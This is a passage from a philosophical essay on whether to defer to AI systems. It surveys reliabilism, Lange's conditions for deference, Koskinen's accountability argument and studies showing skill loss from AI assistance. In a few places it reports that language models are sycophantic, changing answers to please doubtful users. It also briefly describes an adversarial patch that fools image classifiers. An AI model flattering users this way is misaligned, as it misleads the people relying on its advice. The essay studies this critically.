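- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

Each of these checks also has to be reliable. A simulation that depends on random numbers, for instance, is only as reliable as the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reliable processes ends. That seems tolerable, since people who rely on human experts can't trace every chain to its end either. Extending the theory to machine learning is harder. Scientists write down a simulation's equations in advance, often with good reasons to believe them, so they can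 verify the program against those equations. A machine learning system derives its own rule from examples, and nobody can state the rule. Durán has since applied the theory to machine learning, but there it has to rely more on test results.

Duede doubts that test results alone can justify relying on AI. Developers usually keep some of their data out of training and use it for testing. Several versions of a system may do equally well on that data but behave very differently in practice, and developers often can't tell beforehand which will fail. In some domains, unusual cases are also so common and varied that even a large test misses many of them.

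Scientists rely on some instruments they don't understand. Galileo improved his telescopes without knowing how lenses magnified, but Duede points out that a physical process connected what he saw with what was there. A simulation has no such connection, but scientists understand the principles it applies. A deep learning system has neither advantage, so Duede concludes that scientists can't justify relying on it in the way they justify relying on an instrument. They also can't justify it in the way they justify relying on an expert, because nobody can evaluate the system's reasons.

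Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that philosophers have yet to explain how. Studying the experiments that researchers carry out on the systems themselves might help, in his view. Majszak and Sartori reply that the categories "instrument" and "expert" may not be mutually exclusive for AI. Whichever is right, Duede has found a gap in the claim that relying on AI is the same kind of dependence as relying on experts. People know roughly what to ask about a thermometer or a doctor before relying on one, but they agree less about what would justify relying on an AI system.

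### More reliable than a specialist?

Even if an opaque system can deserve deference, someone has to show that a particular system is reliable enough. This is easy in chess because a test game is the same as any other game, and the rules determine who won. It is harder in medicine, where people often have to judge how well the system did.

*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) compared language models with doctors on real clinical cases. Five experts rated the answers on points including the diagnosis, prescription and dosage. Their ratings were fairly consistent, with agreement between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. They agreed more closely about the models than about the doctors, with 0.96 against 0.82 for the diagnosis in Western terms and 0.91 against 0.67 for the ingredients of the prescription.

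Those figures show that the experts could apply the same standard, but not that the AI models gave better answers. The measure tends to rise when answers vary more in quality, because raters can then tell good ones from bad more easily. The ratings also don't show whether a treatment would have worked, since all five experts could prefer an ineffective prescription.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, says that in the vast majority of situations nobody can check whether a test's official answer or a model's treatment plan is correct, so people have to rely on the methods behind them. The researchers looked for cases where a medication label or clinical guideline had missed substantial published evidence of a flaw, and the model's training had missed it too. They concede that these cases involve a fair amount of scientific uncertainty. But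 if a test uses a mistaken guideline as its answer key, a model that repeats the mistake is marked correct and a doctor who knows better is marked wrong. Such a test can show that an AI system agrees with specialists, but it is a poor way to find out whether the system is better than they are.

The mix of cases matters too. Suppose that an AI system is better than a specialist at common cases and worse at rare ones, and that 90% of the cases in a test are common. A clinic that receives difficult referrals might find that only half of its cases are:

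| | Common cases | Rare cases | Score in the test | Score in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 96% | 56% | 92% | 76% |
| Specialist | 88% | 80% | 87% | 84% |

The AI system fairly outscores the specialist on the test, but the clinic would do better to follow the specialist. If the clinic could tell which cases were rare, it would do better still by following the specialist on those and using the AI system for the common ones.

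### Authorities without beliefs

The philosopher Rico Hauswald has proposed that an AI system can be an epistemic authority. On the usual definition, an authority is someone who knows more than others and tells them what she knows, which seems to require beliefs and an intention to communicate. Hauswald noticed that people also defer to things that have neither. According to Bell, he therefore defines an authority as anything that indicates whether a claim is true strongly enough that a person should believe what it indicates. An AI system that reliably detects a disease in scans can meet this definition without believing anything.

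Bell objects that a tree's rings would also meet this standard, since they are a very good guide to the tree's age. He thinks the standard reduces authority to reliability, and he would rather ask how far an AI system resembles a human witness in the respects that matter to a given question. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, though it allows that a person and an AI system together might.

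A defender of the reliability argument can give up the word "authority" without losing much. If tree rings are the best evidence of a tree's age, people should rely on them whether or not philosophers call them an authority. But the word does affect how people treat an answer. Counting the rings is no reason to ignore a dated photograph of someone planting the tree. If an AI system is an authority only because it is a good indicator, its answer also seems like something to weigh with other evidence.

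### Lange's case against preemption by AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He accepts that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities, and asks whether their answers should replace a user's own reasons, as the preemption view holds that human experts' answers should. He sees the appeal, since an AI system may be more accurate than any person in narrow domains and doesn't get tired, but he thinks three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system.

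The first concerns facts that the user knows and the authority has missed. Lange worries that because an AI system is successful and opaque, users will assume it has already considered whatever they know. Grundmann made the same assumption about human experts, but it is less safe with an AI system. A doctor can at least see her patient, whereas a chatbot has only what the user gives it and what it can look up. If the director doesn't mention that the company also repaired the old machine that year, the system can't take the repair into account.

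Lange also returns to Lackey's worry about people who grow up trusting the wrong authorities. An AI system can influence what its users read as well as what they conclude, and they may not notice. He adds that its answers show no hesitation or self-doubt that could warn them. This objection is stronger against a system that someone consults about everything than against one that only reads X-rays.

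His remaining objection is that preemption makes people give up their own grounds for a belief. A doctor who sets aside her medical reasoning and accepts an AI system's unexplained diagnosis has to start again if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. A language model can give her reasons, which may help, but she would have to judge them on their merits.

These are objections to how people defer rather than to the reliability of AI, so they don't refute the numbered argument. Lange's own view is that a user should normally defer to an AI system that has earned authority, but should withhold or reconsider that deference in any of four conditions:

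1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

Lange calls this a total evidence view because the user keeps her own reasons and watches for these four conditions. In practice it is close to preemption with exceptions. If none of the conditions applies, the user defers, and Lange doesn't say how confident the user should be.

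### Could the director use the four conditions?

The director can't know whether her question falls within the system's validated domain unless someone has defined that domain. The makers of a tool for finding tumours in scans can say which scans and patients they tested it on. A general chatbot will answer almost anything, and she can't tell from a high score in a tax examination whether it can judge an unusual redesign at a factory. The records that Ratti and Zuchowski recommend would help her, but she might need a specialist to interpret them.

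She would struggle to notice recurring errors by herself, because most of the system's mistakes about tax law will look to her like good answers. Even if she learned that 20 of its answers were all correct, that would prove little, because a system that is wrong one time in ten would have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. To find the recurring errors, someone would have to collect results from many users and find out which answers were wrong.

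Finding a conflicting authority is easier. She can ask her tax specialist or a second AI system, and if either disagrees with the first system, she has a reason to stop. But Lange's condition applies only if the second source is comparably reliable, and she may not be able to judge that. Two AI systems may also agree because they have made the same mistake.

She knows the factory, so she is best placed to supply facts that the system lacks. She can add them to her question and ask again, as the patient with the rash could tell her doctor about the dates. But she may not know which facts matter in law. A changed answer also wouldn't prove that the new fact was important. Bell mentions that language models tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear, so the model may have changed its answer only because she sounded doubtful.

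Lange recognises that his standard is demanding. An AI system qualifies as an authority only if it has shown sustained accuracy in its domain, if there is some way to keep checking it, and if users can find out when one of the four conditions applies. He thought in 2025 that few systems would easily qualify, and better test scores since then would meet only part of the standard. In his view, the closest were narrow medical imaging systems that had gone through rigorous clinical validation and gave doctors, who can also look at the scan themselves, a way to question odd results.

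## The view that AI lacks what makes experts trustworthy

An AI system could meet every condition Lange sets and still not be answerable for its mistakes in the way the finance director's tax specialist is. If the specialist gets the research credit wrong because he didn't read the engineers' notes, he has let her down, and she can ask him to account for it. She can stop using an AI system that gets the credit wrong, but it has no conduct to account for. Some philosophers think people are justified in relying on experts they can't check partly because experts are answerable for what they say. They conclude that an AI system's good record can't justify relying on it in the same way.

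### Honesty, care and competence

In a 1991 paper, Hardwig asked what could give a layman good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons. Rolin's *Trust in Science* sets out Hardwig's answer, which is mostly about the expert's character. She has to be honest about what she believes and about having good reasons for it. She also has to know what counts as a good reason in her field, be conscientious, and be able to judge how far her knowledge goes. Hardwig thought even competence depends on character, because learning a subject and keeping up with it takes self-discipline and persistence.

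Scientists need the same things from each other. Someone who measures particle tracks for the physics experiment with 99 authors might be as good at it as anyone in the world. But if she measured half the tracks and made up plausible figures for the rest so she could go home, her colleagues would publish a worthless result, and they could not have predicted this from her qualifications.

They might hope to rely on her self-interest instead. If science punished fraud severely enough, even a dishonest physicist would measure every track. Hardwig replied that better institutions reduce the need for good character but can't remove that need, because "there are no 'people-proof' institutions". Rolin reports that the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold agrees, because peer reviewers don't audit every stage of a study and people who discover misconduct often can't punish it effectively.

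Researchers also have to decide which mistakes to risk. Suppose a laboratory tests blood samples from 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. With a low threshold for a positive result, it finds 95 of the 100 but raises 90 false alarms. With a higher threshold, it finds only 80 but raises just nine false alarms. The higher threshold avoids 81 false alarms but misses 15 more cases, so it is better only if missing a case is less than 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The laboratory can't work out from the blood samples whether that is true. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt argues that people who rely on scientists therefore have to trust them to make sound moral judgements about such risks, as well as to be accurate.

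### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI breaks the chain of trust that Hardwig described. Her argument is roughly as follows:

1. Scientists depend on work that they lack the expertise to check, and they can manage this only by trusting one another, not merely by relying on one another.
2. People can trust only agents who can take responsibility for what they do and whom others can hold accountable.
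3. Many AI systems are opaque to everyone, so nobody can take full responsibility for how they work.
4. So scientists who use these systems depend on something they can't trust, and there is nobody behind it whom they could fully trust instead.

Koskinen considers AI extremely useful and doesn't want scientists to give it up, but she concludes that the most widely accepted account of how scientists can justifiably depend on one another doesn't cover their dependence on AI. She exempts AI systems that only suggest ideas. If a system proposes a hypothesis and researchers then confirm it by other means, it doesn't matter how the system arrived at it.

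Scientists have long used instruments they don't understand. A biologist may not know how her microscope's software sharpens an image. Koskinen describes an account on which this is acceptable because somebody else understands the software and takes responsibility for it, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers rather than the bridge. The biologist could also learn how the software works if she had to. Koskinen contrasts this with what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called essential opacity, where human beings, by their nature, cannot know everything about a process that bears on its result. She thinks many AI systems are opaque in this way even to their developers.

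One of Koskinen's examples is a printed patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. To a person it looks like a small, round jumble of colours. When the researchers put it in a scene and took a photograph, the classifiers reported a toaster, whatever else was there. The researchers suspected that the classifiers found the patch more conspicuous than any real object. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but Koskinen worries about errors that are just as serious and harder to see.

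### Does unchecked work always require trust?

Trust between scientists protects them from colleagues who might fake data, steal ideas or cut corners. An image classifier has no motive to do any of these, so it may be enough for an instrument to be reliable, without anyone having to trust it. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, defends this reply to Koskinen with the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists can't follow how it reaches a prediction, but they can compare its predictions with shapes that laboratories have measured. Ortmann thinks it is enough that researchers have compellingly established its reliability for the use in question, and that those researchers deserve trust.

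Ortmann's reply removes the need to trust the system, but users still have to trust the people who tested it. A biologist who reads that AlphaFold2 is accurate has to trust that the testers didn't leave out the proteins it got wrong. Ortmann and Koskinen therefore agree that the chain has to include honest people, but they disagree about what those people have to know. Ortmann thinks they need to know how well the system performs, while Koskinen also wants someone who knows how it works.

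She objects that computational reliabilism, Durán and Formanek's defence of opaque simulations, doesn't distinguish trust from reliance or say who is responsible. Her objection shows that their theory conflicts with the view that science requires trust in accountable people, but not which of the two is wrong. A defender of reliability could reply that philosophers formed that view when the only opaque sources scientists depended on were other people.

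The comparison with instruments works less well when an AI system does more than measure. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, points out that instruments which learn from data make inferences that used to be part of scientists' reasoning. A system that labels a scan "cancer" does some of the interpretation that a thermometer leaves to the doctor. AI systems can also have faults like a bad adviser's, such as the sycophancy of language models, which is close to what the director fears from a specialist who likes to please the chief executive. People can test for sycophancy, but only if they think to do so.

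### Trusting a rope

Koskinen's claim that people can trust only accountable agents depends on a demanding definition of trust. On Nguyen's looser definition, a climber trusts her rope once she stops asking whether it will hold, and a scientist could trust an AI system in the same way. Koskinen mentions another loose definition from the philosopher Philip Nickel, for whom trusting something means believing that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it. This definition also allows trust in machines.

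Koskinen can accept that people have such attitudes towards objects, because she separates whether someone feels trust from whether a responsible scientist may act on it. A climber might be equally unworried about a rope from a maker that tests its products and a rope she found in a ditch, but she would be justified only about the first. Nguyen's definition may therefore describe well how people treat AI systems, but it can't supply the justification that Koskinen says is missing.

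In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) discusses a disagreement between two philosophers, Baron and Fan, about whether a good record can make an AI system trustworthy. Baron holds that people can appropriately trust a system that nobody can explain if they have sound inductive evidence, meaning roughly that it has worked well in enough relevant cases. Fan holds that opacity rules out such trust. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. That seems right if trust means justified reliance. But if trust includes expecting somebody to answer for a failure, even a long record can't establish it, because a machine can be reliable without owing its users anything.

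### Can developers answer for a system they don't understand?

The director could place her trust in the developers instead. In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) argues that developers can take full responsibility for an opaque system. He thinks Koskinen asks too much by requiring them to understand everything relevant about how it works, and that it is enough if they can design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

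In Peters's example, the parents of a three-year-old boy usually have to answer for the damage he does, though they often don't know why he did it and Peters considers the boy's brain more complex than any existing AI. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either. If taking responsibility required full understanding, not even researchers could take responsibility for their own conclusions.

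This example shows less than Peters needs. The parents may have to pay for a neighbour's broken window, but that gives the neighbour no reason to believe what the boy says about who broke it. Likewise, a company can promise to compensate its customers for an AI system's mistakes without being able to vouch for any particular answer.

His example of the researcher is stronger. Koskinen, like Duede, thinks the difference is that scientists can ask a colleague to justify a claim in a way others can examine, regardless of how she first reached it. With an opaque system, they may have only a more or less accurate analysis of how it behaved.

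Peters answers that researchers' reasons are often rationalisations too, and that software tools can produce similar explanations for an AI system's output. But a rationalisation can still be a good argument. Even if a radiologist notices a tumour's ragged edge only after making up her mind, a colleague can check whether the edge is ragged and whether that is a sign of cancer. A software tool's report that a classifier relied on the edge describes only the classifier, so somebody still has to argue that a ragged edge is a sign of cancer.

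Koskinen replied in 2024 that developers can't be epistemically responsible for the processing inside an opaque system, and that these tools don't provide public reasons for their output. Peters disputed both points in *Living with Uncertainty* and added that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even when humans do all the research.

He is more convincing when he says that Koskinen's argument covers less of science than its title suggests. Scientists use many machine learning methods that aren't opaque, such as decision trees, and simple models often do as well as complicated ones on well-organised data. He also warns that if nobody can take full responsibility for opaque systems, the companies that build them have an excuse not to check them properly. Koskinen's example of value judgements shows why this matters. A classifier may miss more cases in one group of patients than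 in another without anyone intending it. The developers can still measure the difference, try to correct it, decide whether to release the system, and answer for that decision.

Even Peters thinks that developers and scientists had not done enough by 2024, since they had not yet agreed on how to record the assumptions and choices behind a scientific AI system and how to show that it suits a given task. A company that sells a system for one kind of scan could do this work, but it would be much harder for the maker of a general chatbot, who doesn't know that the director has a factory.

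### Trusting the person who uses the system

Some philosophers think a person and a tool can form a single agent, so perhaps the scientist who uses an AI system can answer for it. Koskinen discusses a version by Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard, who require the person to be in a position to respond if something goes wrong with the tool. She doubts that a scientist with an opaque classifier is in that position, except when the errors are obvious. Andy Clark drops the requirement, because people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that scientists are stricter than that, and that historians, for example, don't accept recollections without question. She leaves open when scientists should trust a colleague who works this way.

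*Experts or Authorities?* is more hopeful about people who work with AI systems, but denies that the systems themselves can be experts. It draws on virtue epistemology, a group of theories that assess beliefs by the believer's intellectual abilities or character. On this approach, a lucky guess doesn't show knowledge, just as an archer doesn't show skill when a gust of wind carries the arrow to the target. An expert must understand her subject and reach her answers by using her intellectual abilities, so getting them right isn't enough. The paper argues that AI systems don't have the necessary relation to understanding and don't show those abilities, however accurate their predictions are. The University of Zurich's announcement of the paper, *New Publication*, says that this applies to large language models too, and that AI can have at most a weak form of authority in certain contexts.

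But the paper argues that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two together can be both an expert and an authority, and that philosophers should ask whether to trust that combination. This would help the director if her specialist used the AI system, since he knows the law and she could trust him much as before. If she used it herself, neither she nor the system would understand tax law.

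A specialist who understands the tax credit can notice that she has asked the wrong question, deal with a redesign unlike any he has seen, and admit when he doesn't know enough to answer. These abilities are useful to her even if she cares only about getting the right answer. A defender of reliability would point out that researchers can test an AI system for them. They can give it badly framed questions and unfamiliar cases, and check whether it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. A system that did well on all of these tests would give her most of what she wants from the specialist's understanding. One that did well only on familiar cases would be less dependable on unfamiliar ones, where she most needs help.

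### Boisseau against Majszak and Sartori

In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), Boisseau criticises arguments that laypeople may trust AI systems whose workings they can't follow, just as they trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she disputes the idea that human experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from non-experts.

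She is right to resist the inference from trusting opaque experts to trusting opaque AI. People believe experts despite their opacity, which fortune-tellers share. The argument also needs the premise that AI systems have whatever justifies trust in experts. Someone who thinks reliability justifies that trust can support the premise with an AI system's good record. But if Hardwig is right that such trust depends partly on the expert's character, the comparison leaves out much of what matters.

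In the abstract of a talk, in *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau also criticises those who present AI systems as able to "make decisions" or "issue diagnoses", and asks how to understand a relationship in which these systems seem to act as epistemic agents. In a 2024 chapter, *The Metonymical Trap*, she asked whether such descriptions of machines are literal or figurative. The answer bears on trust because a doctor who diagnoses a disease has committed herself to a claim, and her patient can ask her to defend it. If "the system diagnosed the disease" only means that it produced an output which doctors use in diagnosis, nobody has made that commitment until a doctor does.

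Majszak and Sartori argue that Boisseau's objections fail because the analogy concerns authority and trust rather than expertise. This distinction is useful, and it also weakens the argument in *Experts or Authorities?*, because a system that understands nothing might still be the best available guide to some questions.

It helps less with trust. If Majszak and Sartori mean justified reliance, their claim needs only good evidence that the system is reliable, and its lack of expertise is no objection. If they mean relying on someone who will answer for failing, lack of expertise was never the main obstacle. A householder can trust a plumber's apprentice, who is no expert, to turn off the water before he leaves, because he can understand what she is counting on him to do and apologise if he forgets. Majszak and Sartori's suggestion that AI might be both an instrument and an expert doesn't solve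 this problem unless whatever makes AI an expert also makes it accountable.

### When reliability would be enough

The dispute is over whether accountability gives people anything beyond a more reliable source. Suppose the tax specialist and an AI system each give correct advice 90% of the time. The specialist later discovers half of his mistakes, perhaps when he reads a new court decision, and calls the clients in time for them to amend their returns. Each source gives wrong advice to ten of every 100 clients, but only five of the specialist's clients are left with it. His conscientiousness helps them in a way the 90% figure doesn't show.

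A defender of reliability can argue that the comparison should use accuracy after corrections, which is 95% for the specialist and still 90% for the AI system. If its developers built a service that rechecked old answers and warned users of errors, the AI system might match the specialist without becoming accountable to anyone.

Value judgements are harder to deal with in this way. The director may prefer a cautious answer that loses the company some money over a bold one that brings a penalty. She can tell the AI system so, and researchers can test whether it adjusts its advice. But she can only instruct it about risks she has thought of. A specialist who cares what happens to her may think of others, such as the embarrassment of a dispute with the tax authority while the company is up for sale.

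High stakes may also make reliability insufficient for knowledge. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that using AI systems that are often very reliable but opaque undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high. If they are right, a doctor who uses a system that is correct 99 times in 100 might still not know that her patient has cancer. Someone who thinks reliability is enough must either reject their argument or say that a doctor can sometimes be justified in acting without knowledge. The second option is plausible, since doctors often have to treat patients before they are sure of the diagnosis.

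Reliability alone would therefore be enough if honest people had measured it on questions like the user's, if the results still held when those questions changed, and if the measure weighted each kind of mistake as the user would. The user would also have to want only a right answer from the source. These conditions all hold for a club player who asks a chess program for the best move. Biologists who use AlphaFold2 may be in much the same position when their proteins resemble those in the tests. The director is in a different position because nobody has tested the chatbot on redesigns like hers, and if the tax authority challenges the claim, she will want someone who can explain why they thought it was sound.

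## The view that delegating thought weakens the one who delegates

Suppose the finance director asks the AI system whether the redesign qualifies for the research credit and gets the correct answer, which is yes. Suppose also that the system's developers will pay for any mistakes. She will still have to ask again when the engineers redesign another machine next year, because she learned nothing from the first answer about what counts as research. After ten years she might have filed ten correct returns and still be unable to tell a good tax opinion from a bad one.

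People who hold the third view think delegating has harmed her in a way that doesn't show in her returns. She has true answers, but she doesn't understand why they are true, hasn't learned to reach them herself, and is no better at judging the next adviser. The last problem should worry even someone who only wants correct answers, since a poor judge of advice will sooner or later follow bad advice.

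### Kant's walking cart

In his 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant described how comfortable it is to have a book that understands for him, a pastor who has a conscience for him and a doctor who chooses his diet. He thought that people stay dependent out of laziness and fear rather than stupidity. He compared them to toddlers whose guardians keep them in a walking cart and warn them of the dangers of walking alone, although they would learn to walk after a few falls.

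Hardwig called the ideal of thinking for oneself romantic, and nobody could live by it in every field. But his argument doesn't address the narrower point of Kant's walking cart, which is that people learn to judge by practising. A child whose parents always carry her never learns to walk, even though she arrives at the right place every time. This doesn't mean that people should never rely on others' judgement, so anyone who defends Kant's rule today has to say which judgements people should keep practising.

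### Why understanding can't be handed over

If a colleague tells the director that the return is due on 15 April, she knows it as well as he does. But if he tells her that the redesign qualifies because the engineers had to experiment to resolve a technical uncertainty, she can repeat this without understanding it. If she understood it, she could say whether the redesign would still qualify if the engineers had copied a competitor's machine, or notice that another project fails the same test. He can give her examples and correct her mistakes, but she has to work through them herself to understand the reason.

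Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, builds an argument about AI on a similar distinction. Someone can accept that transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections, exist because she has heard that the proof is reliable. Or she can follow the proof. Only in the second case does she have what Hila calls reflective knowledge, which requires access to the reasons that make the belief true or likely to be true. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

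1. A community's knowledge grows only if some people in each field understand the reasons for what they accept.
2. Large language models pass on reliable information, but they have no access to the reasons for it.
3. When reliable answers are easy to get, people have less incentive to work out the reasons.
4. So if people hand over the thinking in their own fields, fewer of them will understand the reasons, and the community's beliefs will be less well founded even if most of them are true.

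Hila doesn't expect everyone to understand everything. Commuters can cross a bridge without knowing structural engineering, as long as the engineers know it and commuters keep some watch on whether the engineers deserve their trust. By this standard, the director does nothing wrong when she relies on others for tax law, but her tax specialist would fail in his duty if he copied an AI system's answer into an opinion without working out whether it was correct.

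The second premise is the weakest. Hila thinks language models only pass on what people have already justified, but a model can also write a new argument that a competent person can check. The worry does not depend on this premise, however. If a model produced only sound proofs and nobody read them, mathematicians would have many more theorems but understand very few of them. The third premise also becomes more plausible as AI systems improve, because people have little reason to work through answers that are almost always right.

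### Is there always more to think about?

In *The lump of cognition fallacy*, Masley argues that critics of chatbots often assume there is a fixed amount of thinking to do, so any thinking the machine does leaves less for the person. He took the name from Louis Anslow, who adapted it from the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Masley says that thinking creates more to think about, just as opening a car factory creates work for mechanics. Someone who watches a film leaves the story, music and lighting to other people, but nobody calls her lazy for not imagining it all herself. After Masley saw *The Lord of the Rings* as a child, he thought about nothing else for days.

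Masley also points out how much thinking people have already handed over. Supermarkets have similar layouts and doors have handles where people expect them, so people can think about something else. Few people think that human research assistants make their employers stupid, and Masley uses chatbots in a similar way, to look for sources that he then reads and checks himself.

Masley accepts that people shouldn't always hand over their thinking. He lists five kinds of case where it is bad to do so:

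- The thinking builds tacit knowledge that the person will need later, as homework does.
- It expresses care for someone else.
- It is a valuable experience in itself.
- Faking it would deceive someone, as on a dating app.
- The problem is extremely important and the person doesn't fully trust whoever would solve it.

Husom (2026), in *Outsourcing thinking*, largely accepts this list and agrees that nobody will run out of things to think about, but he objects that the list covers far more of life than Masley supposes. He would count planning a holiday as a valuable experience, and most personal writing as something it is deceptive to fake. He also thinks that people learn a lot from boring work. As a piano student, he kept playing similar phrases when he tried to improvise jazz, until a tutor explained that good improvisers learn many existing tunes by heart and recombine parts of them. He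 believes that if a chatbot did all the administration for one of his research projects, even perfectly, he would have less of a basis for the project's larger decisions.

Husom describes a second fallacy, the belief that what people think about doesn't matter as long as they think about something. This is a good reply to Masley's main argument, because the director will not learn tax law by spending the time she saves thinking hard about pensions.

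Part of their disagreement is about values. Some people enjoy planning a holiday and others only want to go on it, and no experiment could show which of them is right. The rest is about facts. Masley regards searching for sources as drudgery, while Husom suspects that drudgery often teaches people something they will miss later. Masley can probably hand over the searching safely because he already knows how to tell a good source from a bad one, which he may have learned partly by searching. A student who has never searched for sources may lack that skill. She would also struggle to apply the first item on Masley's list, because beginners seldom know which knowledge they will need.

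### What workers report

In a 2025 paper, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft reported a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI for a task reported doing less critical thinking on it, while those more confident in their own abilities reported doing more. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) count this survey among the largely correlational evidence about AI and thinking.

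The survey also measured how much effort people remembered making, rather than how well they could think. A worker who trusts AI to shorten an email and doesn't think hard about the result may be using her time sensibly. To find out whether people lose an ability or fail to acquire one, researchers have to test them without the AI.

### Learning to program with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used before. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. On average, they had not finished the tasks significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But they all finished both tasks within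 the 35-minute limit, while four of the 26 programmers without the assistant did not.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the unaided programmers made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them, much as Kant's toddlers learn from their falls. Missing out on this skill is a problem because people need it to supervise AI-written code.

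Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the group as mostly junior. Even experienced programmers are beginners with a library they have never seen, and the unaided programmers did better on average at every level of experience.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant, and sorted them into six groups:

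| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then had the AI write the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
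| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

These groups are very small, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the last group handed over as much of the writing as the first and took less than five minutes longer. If the difference is real, people can let an AI system do the work and still learn from it, provided they then work to understand what it did.

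Many people don't make that effort. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

### Understanding one's own work

A programmer can also use AI on a task she already knows how to do and not understand the result. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some students had an AI agent that edited their code directly, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent produced better pages in less time. But they did much worse on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular piece was for, though not on questions about what would happen if the code changed. The overall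 difference was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large.

The students then had to add features to their pages without the agent. Those who had used it did no worse, and if anything slightly better, because they started with better code. But among students whose first pages were equally good, those who had used the agent found it harder to extend them. An employer who cared only about the finished page might reasonably choose the agent, as long as it could repair whatever broke.

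These students knew and said that they understood less, but they still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. So people can report fairly accurately what they have learned without changing how they work.

Memory shows a similar gap. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 people wrote code with or without AI and then tried to recall a line of it. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the unaided group recalled one accurately, against 48% of the AI group. Two days later the figures were 65% and 45%, and 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, against 4% of the unaided group. Programmers can look up a line they have forgotten, but the loss matters more if they have also forgotten why the line is there.

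### What a quarter of an hour can do

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments to find out how people perform just after they lose an AI assistant. In the first two, participants worked on fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, and some of them had an assistant that already knew the answers. The researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems, which everyone had to solve alone. The third experiment did the same with reading comprehension. The results on those last problems were:

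| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by asking the AI. They kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the others, so the AI group probably included more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

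In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said that they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for people who never had AI. Those who had the assistant but chose not to use it solved 89%. They probably did better than the people without AI because they were different to begin with, perhaps more determined. The poor results of those who asked for answers may likewise be partly due to differences that existed before the experiment.

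The unaided group probably did better because they had just had more practice, and because people who had been getting answers in seconds found it irritating to go back to working them out. A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. Participants also received the same payment whatever they did, so they had little reason to persist. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which would make them more likely to ask for help the next time. This could matter a great deal if it happened every day for years, but they tested people only once, immediately after taking the assistant away.

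### Doctors after the software is switched off

Evidence about skills that people already have and use at work comes mainly from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works.

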